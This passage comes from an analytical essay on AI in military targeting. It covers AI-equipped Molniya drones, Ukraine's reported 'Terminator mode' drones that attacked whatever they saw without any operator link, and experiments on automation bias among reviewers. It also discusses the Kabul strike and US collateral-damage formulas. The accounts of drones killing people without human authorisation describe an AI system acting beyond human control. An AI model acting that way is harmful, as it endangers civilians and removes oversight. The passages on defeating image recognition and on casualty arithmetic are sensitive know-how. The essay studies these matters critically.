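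The ordinary Molniya has a declared range of up to 40 kilometres, which would take 24 minutes to fly at an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour. Suppose one car arrives at a petrol station every two minutes and stays for five. On average, two or three cars are at the pumps at launch. By the time the drone gets there, those cars have left and 12 more have arrived. A photograph of an empty forecourt taken just before launch would be almost useless for predicting who is there at impact, so the attacker would have to estimate the danger from the usual traffic at that hour.

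A fighter may also be wounded or surrender, or an ambulance may stop beside a military truck. The drone may drift and find something other than what its operators examined. Even the warning of an attack makes people move. In Zaporizhzhia, the victims were near the wall because they were sheltering or running for cover.

Artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, and nobody thinks this makes artillery unlawful. But a shell is in the air for a minute or two at most, and it doesn't search for a target. Cruise missiles fly for longer, but planners have usually chosen the exact building beforehand. An attacker who uses a drone without a link can reduce the danger by choosing targets whose surroundings rarely change, such as a fenced military fuel depot at night, rather than a petrol station beside an apartment building, where they change often.

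Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI because, unlike an unguided bomb, a weapon that can see may be able to call off its own strike. In principle, software could turn a drone away if people appeared beside the target. This would partly make up for the lack of operator control after launch, but only if the designers included such an instruction and the software reliably recognised people who were running, lying down or standing behind a wall. The published descriptions of the Molniya's code mention objects it was trained to attack but don't mention any it was trained to avoid.

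### Ukraine's own autonomous attacks

Ukraine appears to have tried this kind of attack first. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company Aero Center makes drones, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier with ten quadcopters. The blog Crooks and Liars quotes the magazine at length in *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026). The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which software searched for targets and attacked them. "Everything it sees will be killed", Kokhanovskyy said. The drones had no link to their operators and sent no video.

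Nobody saw the attacks. The unit later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, and found a few dead soldiers and a truck. People concluded that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers and destroyed the truck, according to Inshe TV, a Ukrainian outlet that summarised the magazine's report. Kokhanovskyy had not been present, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about the test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says two soldiers died and calls the test, if true, the most concrete confirmation yet that a machine killed someone on its own decision. A UN panel's report on drones in Libya in 2020 had led to similar claims, which remain disputed because it was never clear whether those drones had chosen their own targets.

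If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, the test's method is more troubling than that of the Zaporizhzhia attack. The Russian operators had at least picked one address. The Ukrainian unit would have had to make sure in advance that the search area contained no protected people, including civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, because a drone that attacks everything it sees would not spare them. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying an Ars Technica article, says such a drone may also hit its own side.

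Ukraine later went further. In July, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, said that a drone that chooses its targets without a radio link had been tested in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but was not being mass-produced (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He said the drones had attacked fuel storage and military equipment and had not killed any civilians. Without a video link, somebody would have had to check afterwards what the drones had hit and whether any civilians had died. Fedorov is enthusiastic about robotic warfare and named this weapon among the technologies he might work on if he moved to the private sector.

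These statements seem to conflict with Ukraine's official position. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* quotes a spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian military technology programme, as saying that a human always authorises drone strikes. The spokesperson may have meant only drones in regular use, or may count the decision to launch as authorisation. If the latter, the statement would also be true of the Zaporizhzhia drone and would give civilians very little assurance.

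The drones Ukraine uses on a large scale seem to leave the choice of target to a person. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (2026) describes a campaign against trucks, fuel tankers and railway wagons up to 150 miles behind the front. One drone in the campaign, the American-made Hornet, reportedly lets an operator select an object, which software may have flagged, and then attacks it by itself. One person could then supervise several drones, but would have to divide their attention if two found trucks at the same moment.

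### Few measurements and many disguises

Neither country seems to have published a measured hit rate for autonomous drones in 2025 or 2026. Azhnyuk told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but he sells the drones. Beskrestnov told a Ukrainian broadcaster that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month (NV, *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many of those drones had AI, or what the ones that got through hit.

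The 2024 test allows only a crude estimate of the hit rate. If the ten quadcopters killed two soldiers and destroyed a truck, and each hit took one drone, three of the ten found a target. The other seven may have crashed, missed or hit something the inspecting pilots did not notice. To get a real hit rate, a commander would have to count every drone launched and establish what each one struck, including anything it should not have struck. Such a record matters most for drones that send nothing back, but it is also hardest to compile for them.

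People near the front are trying to lower the hit rate, whatever it is. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia has put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and that plastic sheets stand at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Russian units have painted trucks with zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes make a truck look different from the pictures the software learned from. The trick would not work for long, because engineers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians can then change the pattern.

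This contest could endanger civilians. Software that has to recognise trucks in any paint scheme may need a looser definition of a military truck, and Ukraine's campaign takes place partly on roads that civilians share. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy warned of this kind of error, saying that software trained on military buses must not classify school buses as military. Humphreys noted that a person can easily recognise a truck despite the stripes. A Hornet operator therefore has a chance to correct the software if it misses a military truck or mistakes a civilian one for a military one, but nobody can correct a drone that has no link.

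## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

A person who can overrule targeting software may not notice when it is wrong. Psychologists test this by asking people to make a decision, showing them a machine's advice and letting them change their answer. The experimenters know the correct answer, so they can count two kinds of mistake: switching from a right answer to the machine's wrong one, which shows automation bias, and keeping a wrong answer after seeing the machine's correct one, which shows algorithm aversion.

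Both counts are necessary because a reviewer who never changes an answer shows no automation bias by this measure, and one who always follows the machine's advice shows no aversion. Ignoring good data can also kill people, as it did when the crew of the Vincennes overlooked the correct altitude on their consoles.

The method has two weaknesses as a guide to targeting. It doesn't detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as with the American staff who expected Maven to flag outdated files. It also makes participants commit to an answer before they see the advice, whereas a reviewer working through a target list usually sees the software's proposal first. Real reviewers may therefore be easier to mislead than the participants.

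### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course of 529 students in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, they used only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

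Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds. They had ten or seven seconds to answer, and the harder rounds hid one feature completely. Except in some rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They varied all this at random, along with whether the advice was correct.

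The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI, about 18 per cent of the public switched to the AI's advice when it was wrong, compared with 8 per cent of the cadets. The cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when their adviser, human or machine, was extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Testing made little difference to how often the public changed their answers.

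The true gap between the cadets and the public may be wider, because the percentages include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so agreed with the AI's bad advice from the start. During practice, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If each group's first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, about 11 per cent of the cadets who began with the right answer gave it up, compared with 35 per cent of the public.

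Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases. This finding is less secure. They calculated the percentages from about as many answers as there were easier rounds with any AI advice, right or wrong. If half the advice was correct, the 45 per cent must include nearly everyone who received correct advice, and so presumably many who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. On the same assumption, roughly one in ten of the answers given after correct advice switched towards it, in each group. Fewer cadets than members of the public probably had a mistake to correct, so the cadets who did may have accepted help more readily.

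The paper's overall switching rates are also inconsistent. Its summary tables give 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, but its text gives rates about half as high. The cadets have the lower rate in both versions.

The paper acknowledges that it cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference, or separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer. It recommends testing sergeants, older officers and other branches of the military. It argues that the three-year gap between the surveys does not matter because the task requires no knowledge of technology, although far fewer people had used a chatbot in 2022. The results also cast doubt on whether lessons about AI made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the combined sample, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. General military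 training, the academy's selection of students or greater effort on the task could explain the result instead.

### Two earlier experiments

The public sample came from a larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (journal publication 2024). They gave the aeroplane task to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge of AI understand enough to trust a machine but not enough to recognise its limits.

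These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they are not error rates. Few respondents scored near the top of the scale, so the fall to 16 per cent is less certain than the rise before it. Skill at the task also made a difference. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. An army can more easily teach analysts to recognise aircraft than give them all a deep knowledge of AI.

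Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes. They first showed participants pictures of children and of damage from a drone strike to make them take the decisions seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

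When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 students in the first experiment changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 per cent to 54 per cent. In the second experiment, 423 adults online changed theirs in 67 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. If a person is right 65 per cent of the time and the robot disagrees at random, the robot is right in only 35 per cent of the disagreements, so people who defer to it will usually be wrong.

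When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A commander told that an analyst and a program agree should therefore ask whether the analyst reached the answer independently. Participants showed some caution, because they were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

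The paper notes that its task was not very stressful, bore no resemblance to real military procedures and did not involve experts. In the easier aeroplane rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide. Those judging the drone photographs could not look at the symbol again, which may explain why so many gave way. A reviewer who sees only a program's summary of a target has a similar problem.

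### Time, fatigue, explanations and error rates

The evidence is mixed on whether people in a hurry rely more on a machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone followed wrong advice to a wrong answer. Under the time limit, the experts relied more on the AI, and these mistakes were larger but no more frequent. Some of the 7 per cent may be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert may judge the same image differently two weeks later even without advice.

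*Offloading Score* (2026), a study of programmers using AI tools, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust" and cites Rosbach and colleagues, among others. But Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed, because people in some experiments relied less on machines when time was short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to accept AI recommendations when they had more time. Extra time can help a reviewer catch a mistake, but it can also let them talk themselves out of a correct answer.

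*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 36 active-duty US personnel trained to look for threats on the seabed in sonar images. They stayed awake for more than 24 hours and did the task four times, once without help while still alert and three times with software that highlighted possible targets but missed some and raised false alarms. As they grew tired, their accuracy with the software held steady, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. Because they never did the task tired and without help, the experiment can't show how much of their steady accuracy was due to the software.

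Explanations don't necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review, write that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The methods that work best make users check the output for themselves. An explanation should make people readier to reject bad advice, and it does harm if it only makes all advice more persuasive. Testing this requires varying the machine's reliability as well as its explanations, as *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* does. Its participants choose uncrewed vehicles for missions, and its designers consulted the Australian military.

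People can also become worse at checking a machine as it becomes more accurate. According to an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Real users may see a long run of correct advice before a mistake. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, an older experiment on choosing which enemy to attack, imitated this by giving people 50 correct recommendations, then 200 more, 40 of which were wrong.

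How users should check a machine also depends on the kind of error it tends to make. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* used two versions of a mine-detection aid, both correct 83 per cent of the time. The first raised false alarms in 12 per cent of the scenes without a mine and missed 22 per cent of the mines. The second raised false alarms in 24 per cent and missed 10 per cent. Users of the first would need to search more carefully where it had found nothing, and users of the second would need to question its warnings.

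Much of this evidence still applies to targeting only by inference. The sonar operators were serving personnel doing a version of their own job, but they were searching the seabed, not deciding whether a person was a civilian. The cadets were officers in training. The finding that time pressure makes mistakes larger comes from research on pathologists, and research on automation bias began in aviation.

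### What a reviewer adds

Armies often answer criticism of targeting software by saying that a person approves every strike. That review makes the target list more accurate only if the person rejects wrong targets at a higher rate than correct ones. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are mistakes. If the reviewer rejects 10% of each group, 810 lawful targets and 90 mistakes remain, so mistakes still make up 10% of the list.

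| Reviewer | Mistakes rejected | Lawful targets rejected | Mistakes among remaining strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Accepts nearly everything and rejects 2% at random | 2 | 18 | 98 of 980 (10%) |
| Rejects half at random | 50 | 450 | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Catches 80% of mistakes and wrongly rejects 5% of lawful targets | 80 | 45 | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |

The reviewer who accepts nearly everything prevents two wrong strikes and leaves the error rate unchanged. One Israeli officer described a 20-second review to confirm that a target was male. Such a review would do little better, though Kahn and colleagues think reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect.

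A reviewer who rejects half the targets at random prevents 50 wrong strikes but also discards 450 lawful targets. The commander could achieve the same result without a reviewer by attacking a random half of the list. If he then asks the software for enough new targets to make up 1,000 strikes, the expected number of wrong strikes returns to 100.

Random rejection improves the outcome only if the list was not worth attacking. Suppose one wrong strike does more harm than ten correct ones do good. Attacking all 1,000 targets would then cause net harm, so removing some at random would help, though less than removing all of them.

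A reviewer who can also change "civilian" to "military" may do even more damage. If a machine labels 90 per cent of buildings correctly and the reviewer reverses a fifth of its labels at random, accuracy falls to 74 per cent, because 72 of every 100 buildings keep a correct label and two gain one. In some of the new mistakes, the reviewer would be adding a civilian building to the target list.

The careful reviewer in the last row is much more useful, but nobody can tell which row describes a real headquarters just by knowing that a person approved each strike. Finding out requires measuring both the share of mistakes the reviewers catch and the share of lawful targets they wrongly reject.

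### Deciding before seeing the advice

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they see a recommendation, or showing it only if they ask. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance among people planning healthy meals. In their own experiments, however, participants answered before learning the robot's view, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. Deciding first is therefore unlikely to be enough unless the reviewer can go back to the evidence.

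Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also take longer. In another experiment described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, people under time pressure answered faster and with similar accuracy when they saw the advice first. An air defence crew might reasonably prefer to work that way, while staff reviewing buildings usually have the extra minutes to decide before seeing the advice.

Reviewers know that the software proposed every entry on a target list, even if the screen hides its reasons. A headquarters could prevent this by mixing in places the software had not proposed and asking reviewers to describe each site from the images before they see its label. These descriptions would also give investigators a record of what reviewers thought before the software influenced them.

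### Seeded false targets

If the software is good, mistakes on its list will be rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed a larger share of the items they were looking for as those items became rarer. In one of its studies, where the items appeared in 10 per cent of cases, individuals missed more than half of them.

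A headquarters could make mistakes less rare by adding targets it knows to be wrong. If a list of 1,000 contains ten real mistakes, adding 90 false targets raises the share of wrong entries from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, which gives reviewers more reason to look carefully. If they caught 63 of the 90, the commander could estimate that they also catch about 70 per cent of the real mistakes, provided the false targets are equally hard to spot. Catching a hospital with a red cross on its roof, for example, would not show that reviewers would notice that a former barracks has become a school.

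Reviewing the extra 90 at 14.4 minutes each would take almost 22 hours of staff time. Reviewers would probably also reject more lawful targets, because the same study found that people raised more false alarms as what they were looking for became more common. The greatest danger is that somebody attacks a false target that gets through review. The headquarters would have to mark the false targets in a separate system that prevents anyone from assigning a weapon to them, even if every reviewer approves.

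### A second source

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had nothing to check their screen against. Requiring a second source would address that problem, provided it is independent of the first. Two reviewers who each catch half the mistakes will together catch 75 per cent if they work from separate evidence, but may catch little more than 50 per cent if they both rely on the same summary.

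Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote can make things worse. If each of three independent reviewers misses 60 per cent of the mistakes, a majority vote misses about 65 per cent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found that combining more people's judgements did not reduce misses in the study where most individuals were already missing the rare cases. Letting any one reviewer stop a strike would work better, because all three would miss only about 22 per cent of the mistakes. However, it would also block more lawful targets. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, the three together would block about 14 per cent.

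A second AI program is not necessarily a second source either, because two programs trained on the same outdated records can repeat the same mistake. Their agreement may also pressure the reviewer to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured accuracy and pressure to conform when people received advice from several AIs on 50 prediction tasks. For a building, a better second source would be a recent image examined by someone who has not seen the software's label.

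### Limits on targets per shift

A limit on the pace of review would stop faster software from shortening each review, though part of a long list would have to wait. The sonar experiment also supports limiting how long reviewers stay awake. Operators' confidence predicted their mistakes less well when they were tired, so a rule that sends a case to a second reviewer only when the first is unsure would become less reliable late in a long shift.

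More time may not improve a review if people spend it on the machine's answer instead of the evidence. In the *Raising the Stakes* (2025) experiment, people deliberated longer when the stakes were higher, but tended to rely more on the AI when it was wrong. A rule that guarantees reviewers a minimum time should therefore also specify what they must examine, starting with the original images and the date of the file.

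## The 2021 Kabul strike and how well people judge the risk to civilians

On 29 August 2021, an American team in Kabul watched an aid worker for about eight hours, decided that he was preparing an attack, and killed him and nine members of his family with a drone missile. The team had far more time than the officer in Gaza who described spending 20 seconds on a name, yet it also attacked the wrong man. Claims that a machine would judge the danger to civilians better or worse than people do need to be compared with a record of human judgments. The Kabul strike is a useful place to start because lack of time explains little of the mistake.

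Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans outside Kabul airport, where the United States was evacuating people. A strike cell in Qatar had the job of stopping further attacks, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The cell wrongly identified Zemari Ahmadi as a threat and followed his car. Ahmadi worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation.

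The evidence against Ahmadi was weak. Intelligence had warned of a white Toyota Corolla, and he drove one, as did many other people in Kabul. During the day he stopped at several addresses and loaded containers into the car. The team thought they might hold explosives, but the New York Times later reported that he had been filling them with water.

Watching an innocent man for longer can make him look more guilty. Suppose he does ten things an hour that a drone can see, and one in 20 looks suspicious by chance. The team should expect to see at most one suspicious act in the first hour, but four over eight hours. Those four may feel like a pattern unless somebody also counts the 76 ordinary acts.

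The team fired after Ahmadi had arrived home. The advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict named the dead as Ahmadi, three of his children aged 20, 16 and 10, a cousin aged 30, and five children aged between two and seven. The drone operators and analysts did not realise that children were there, according to The News International's *Pentagon*. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) lists among the errors the failure to notice a child who was visible on the video shortly before the strike.

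At first the United States said it had hit an operative of Islamic State's Afghan branch. The New York Times questioned that account, and in September General Frank McKenzie, the head of Centcom, admitted the strike had hit the wrong target.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the case. His team interviewed 29 people and studied the data that the strike team had used. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to treat new information as support for what one already believes. It resembles the "scenario fulfilment" that Navy specialists saw on the Vincennes, and it can occur even when the initial belief doesn't come from a machine.

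Said found no criminal negligence and no breach of the law of war. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling the case an "aggregate process breakdown". As Broude and Levy (2019) explain, investigators may consider only the information available when the decision was made. A mistaken strike can therefore be lawful if those responsible did everything feasible to check. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether they did so in Kabul, because the Pentagon classified the full report and published only a one-page summary, according to The Intercept (2021).

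*DoD Says Botched Afghanistan Airstrike in Final Days of War* (2021) attributes the strike to poor intelligence and rushed decisions. The last decision may well have been rushed, since the team believed an attack was close. But a ninth hour of watching would probably have added more signs of the same kind. The changes Said recommended to strike procedures include steps against confirmation bias. One such step is to assign someone to argue that the suspect is innocent, early enough that they can check where he works.

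### How American staff estimate civilian harm

American staff make a collateral damage estimate for most strikes with bombs, missiles or artillery. Two versions of the method are public, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) and its 2015 revision. The current version, from July 2024, may differ in detail. Analysts qualify in a five-day course, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus (2026).

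The analyst first confirms that someone else has positively identified the target, and stops if nobody has. The 2015 revision reworded the first question to make it clearer that identifying the target is not the analyst's job. The analyst also checks whether the rules of engagement allow the attack and whether civilians also use the target.

Next, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for homes, schools, hospitals and other protected places inside it. The first hazard area is large enough for nearly any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If it contains nothing civilian, and the target itself raises no special concern such as a chemical leak, the estimate is "low" and the method puts no restrictions on the weapon. An analyst who has no image less than 90 days old must tell the commander about the added risk. At Minab, an analyst following that rule would have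 either looked at a recent picture of the school or warned the commander that the picture was old.

If there are civilian buildings in the hazard area, the analyst looks for a weapon or a way of using it that would spare them. A smaller warhead has a smaller hazard area. A delayed fuse lets a bomb burst underground or inside the target building, so that the earth or walls absorb fragments. Aircraft can attack from a direction that sends most of the fragments away from a neighbouring house, or aim at the end of the target farthest from it. Some choices protect one group but endanger another. For example, a shell that bursts in the air does less harm to people indoors but is more dangerous to anyone outside.

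At the first three of the method's five levels, "low" means that a person standing in the open beyond the hazard area has less than a 10 per cent chance of being seriously wounded by the weapon's main effects, so people can still be hurt.

When no choice of weapon clears the area, the analyst estimates casualties. The 2009 version gives the formula, applied to each affected building:

casualties = (floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × share of the building affected × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

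Tables for each region give the number of people by day and by night. The casualty factor for a neighbouring building is 1 if any part of it lies in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if it touches only the outer half.

Suppose a house has two floors of 2,000 square feet each, half of it lies in the hazard area, and the table gives three people per 1,000 square feet at night. The analyst then counts six people in the affected half. A factor of 1 gives an estimate of six casualties, while a factor of 0.25 gives 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to two. Moving the aim point by a few feet can therefore cut the estimate by two-thirds, although the real danger changes only gradually.

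Finally, the commander weighs the expected harm against the military advantage and decides whether a higher authority must approve the strike. Under the 2009 version, if the estimated casualties exceeded a set number, called the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the defence secretary or the president made the decision unless they had delegated it. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US military for more than a decade, said the cutoff rose in late 2016, according to *Larry Lewis*, CNA's page of his remarks to the press.

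The US military dropped the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the newspaper that such a number forces commanders to discuss what harm is acceptable. The Pentagon said its estimates were rigorous enough without one. Holewinski is right, but a cutoff can also end the discussion, because staff who know that five casualties need no further approval may treat five as permitted for any target. Israeli officers said this happened with junior militants in Gaza.

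### What the estimate leaves out

The method counts the civilians around a target and assumes that the target is what the commander thinks it is. If a commander mistakes three farmers in a car on an empty road for fighters, the estimate is zero civilian deaths, but the strike kills three civilians. In Kabul, even a perfect forecast of the missile's effects would have counted Ahmadi as a combatant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note in both versions that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, a mistake made before the calculation begins.

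It also omits people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. To make up for this, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to study the usual movements around a target. The method assumes weapons work as designed and leaves out secondary explosions, such as a fuel tank catching fire.

The population tables are averages, so they have the same weakness as the Israeli program that estimated how many people were left in a house. American analysts are supposed to replace the table's figure when they have better information about a particular building, but this takes time. When a target may soon disappear, an aircrew, a forward observer or an air controller can make a "field" estimate instead, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded and riskier form of the method.

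The method is still useful, because without a blast model commanders would choose larger bombs than they needed. But the model cannot identify who is in a car. A "low" risk estimate means that the weapon is unlikely to hurt the civilians the staff know about, and it gives the commander no new information about whether the target is lawful.

### How often people are wrong

Much of the public evidence about these mistakes comes from Lewis and his colleagues at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. By 2022, they had analysed about 2,000 incidents from several wars (Lewis and Ilachinski, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, 2022). In about half of the incidents they examined from Afghanistan, forces had attacked civilians after mistaking them for the enemy.

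CNA (2018) gives examples of troops mistaking civilians for combatants. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. After a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. A helicopter crew attacked a convoy of women and children because the crew believed they were preventing an attack. Soldiers also misidentify their own side, and friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003.

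Lewis and Ilachinski distinguish two types of this mistake. In one, forces see a threat in how civilians look or behave. In the other, they attach correct information about a real enemy to the wrong person. The Kabul strike seems to have involved both, since the team looked for a white Corolla, found the wrong one and then interpreted its driver's errands as hostile.

When forces hit a real military target and harmed civilians nearby, the harm was mostly unexpected. Staff had missed people inside a building or vehicle, or civilians had arrived after staff estimated the risk to them. Some follow-up strikes killed people who had come to help the wounded, because nobody had adequately reassessed the risk before the second attack.

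Between 2006 and 2008, the American military tried to reduce civilian harm in Afghanistan, but it mistakenly assumed that its forces were hitting the right targets and hurting bystanders. The number of incidents kept rising. After 2009, commanders used data on the causes to change their orders and training, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff, found no apparent loss of military effectiveness or increase in deaths among friendly troops.

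These studies do not show how often people identify targets correctly, because they start from incidents in which civilians came to harm. Misidentification could cause about half of those incidents whether human judgement was very good or rather poor. Suppose forces make 1,000 strikes, attack the wrong people in ten and hit unseen bystanders in another ten. Misidentification then causes half the incidents, and people identified 99 per cent of their targets correctly. If both numbers were 100, misidentification would still cause half the incidents, but people would have identified 90 per cent of their targets correctly.

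A comparison per engagement is more informative. Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international politics, reported Lewis's finding that drone engagements in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than engagements by crewed aircraft. Drones and crewed aircraft may have flown different missions against different targets, so the type of aircraft may not explain the whole gap. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the common belief that being able to watch a target for hours is enough to protect civilians.

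Official counts of the dead are also unreliable. According to the 2013 study, reliable figures for Afghanistan exist only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, and casualties from air strikes were especially hard to confirm. The NATO-led force began counting in late 2008, partly to answer outside allegations.

In December 2021, the New York Times published its Civilian Casualty Files, a collection of Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths, mostly in Iraq and Syria. Its reporters also visited strike sites. They found that the military had repeatedly failed to identify targets correctly or notice civilians, and that its investigators often had not visited the site or interviewed a survivor. The files cover only deaths that somebody reported, so they also can't be used to calculate an error rate for all strikes. The Kabul strike suggests that official counts of civilian deaths tend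 to be too low. The Pentagon corrected its account after reporters had visited the family's house and spoken to relatives, and it might not have done so after a strike on a remote village.

Congress requires an annual report on civilian casualties, and the latest, from the Department of War (2026), mainly covers operations in 2025. Testing casualty estimates requires comparing the forecast and result of each strike, which a casualty count alone does not do. If 100 strikes each carried an estimate of one casualty and investigators later found 180, analysts should nearly double their estimates. If investigators found 40, the method would be too cautious and might be stopping lawful attacks. Defense Daily quotes an argument for recalibrating the method in either case. The Pentagon does not seem to have published such a comparison.

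### How many deaths are too many

Even with a perfect forecast, the commander would still have to decide whether the expected harm is excessive. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts agree on such judgments. They questioned 289 academic experts on the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from two countries, and a group of lay people.

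The researchers looked at whether experts gave similar answers, responded to the facts that should matter, and resisted bias. Unlike the lay people, both the academics and the officers responded well to relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group came reasonably close to agreement on particular cases.

These findings are compatible. For example, one officer might accept two civilian deaths to kill a junior enemy officer and ten to kill a senior commander, while another might accept 20 and 100. Both raise the limit fivefold for the more important target, so both apply the principle sensibly. But if a strike on the senior commander would probably kill 50 civilians, the first officer would call it unlawful and the second would approve it.

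Real officers have orders, lawyers and colleagues to guide them, so their decisions may vary less than answers to a questionnaire. However, officers can agree because they follow the same orders, even if their decisions are wrong. If a headquarters sets a limit of 15 deaths, its staff will reject the same strikes, and they would agree just as much if the limit were five.

In a follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, three of the researchers argue that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They suggest a virtue ethics approach to proportionality, which asks what a person of good character would do instead of looking for a rule. This may describe honest commanders well, but it would be hard to use in an investigation because two people of good character may still choose different numbers.

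The law still has meaning, since nearly everyone would condemn killing 100 civilians to destroy one truck. But in the wide range of less clear-cut cases, informed people who accept the same rule disagree about what it permits.

### What to compare a machine with

| Judgement | Common human error | What researchers have measured | Can investigators find a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target lawful? | Taking civilians for fighters | Its share of harmful incidents, but not the error rate per target | Usually, if they can reach the site and witnesses |
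| Who else is there? | Missing people indoors or those who arrive late | Some incidents and incomplete counts | Usually, by the same means |
| What will the weapon do? | Relying on tables that do not fit the place | Weapon tests, but few published comparisons with real strikes | Yes |
| Is the expected harm excessive? | Experts reach different limits | The disagreement itself | Only in extreme cases |

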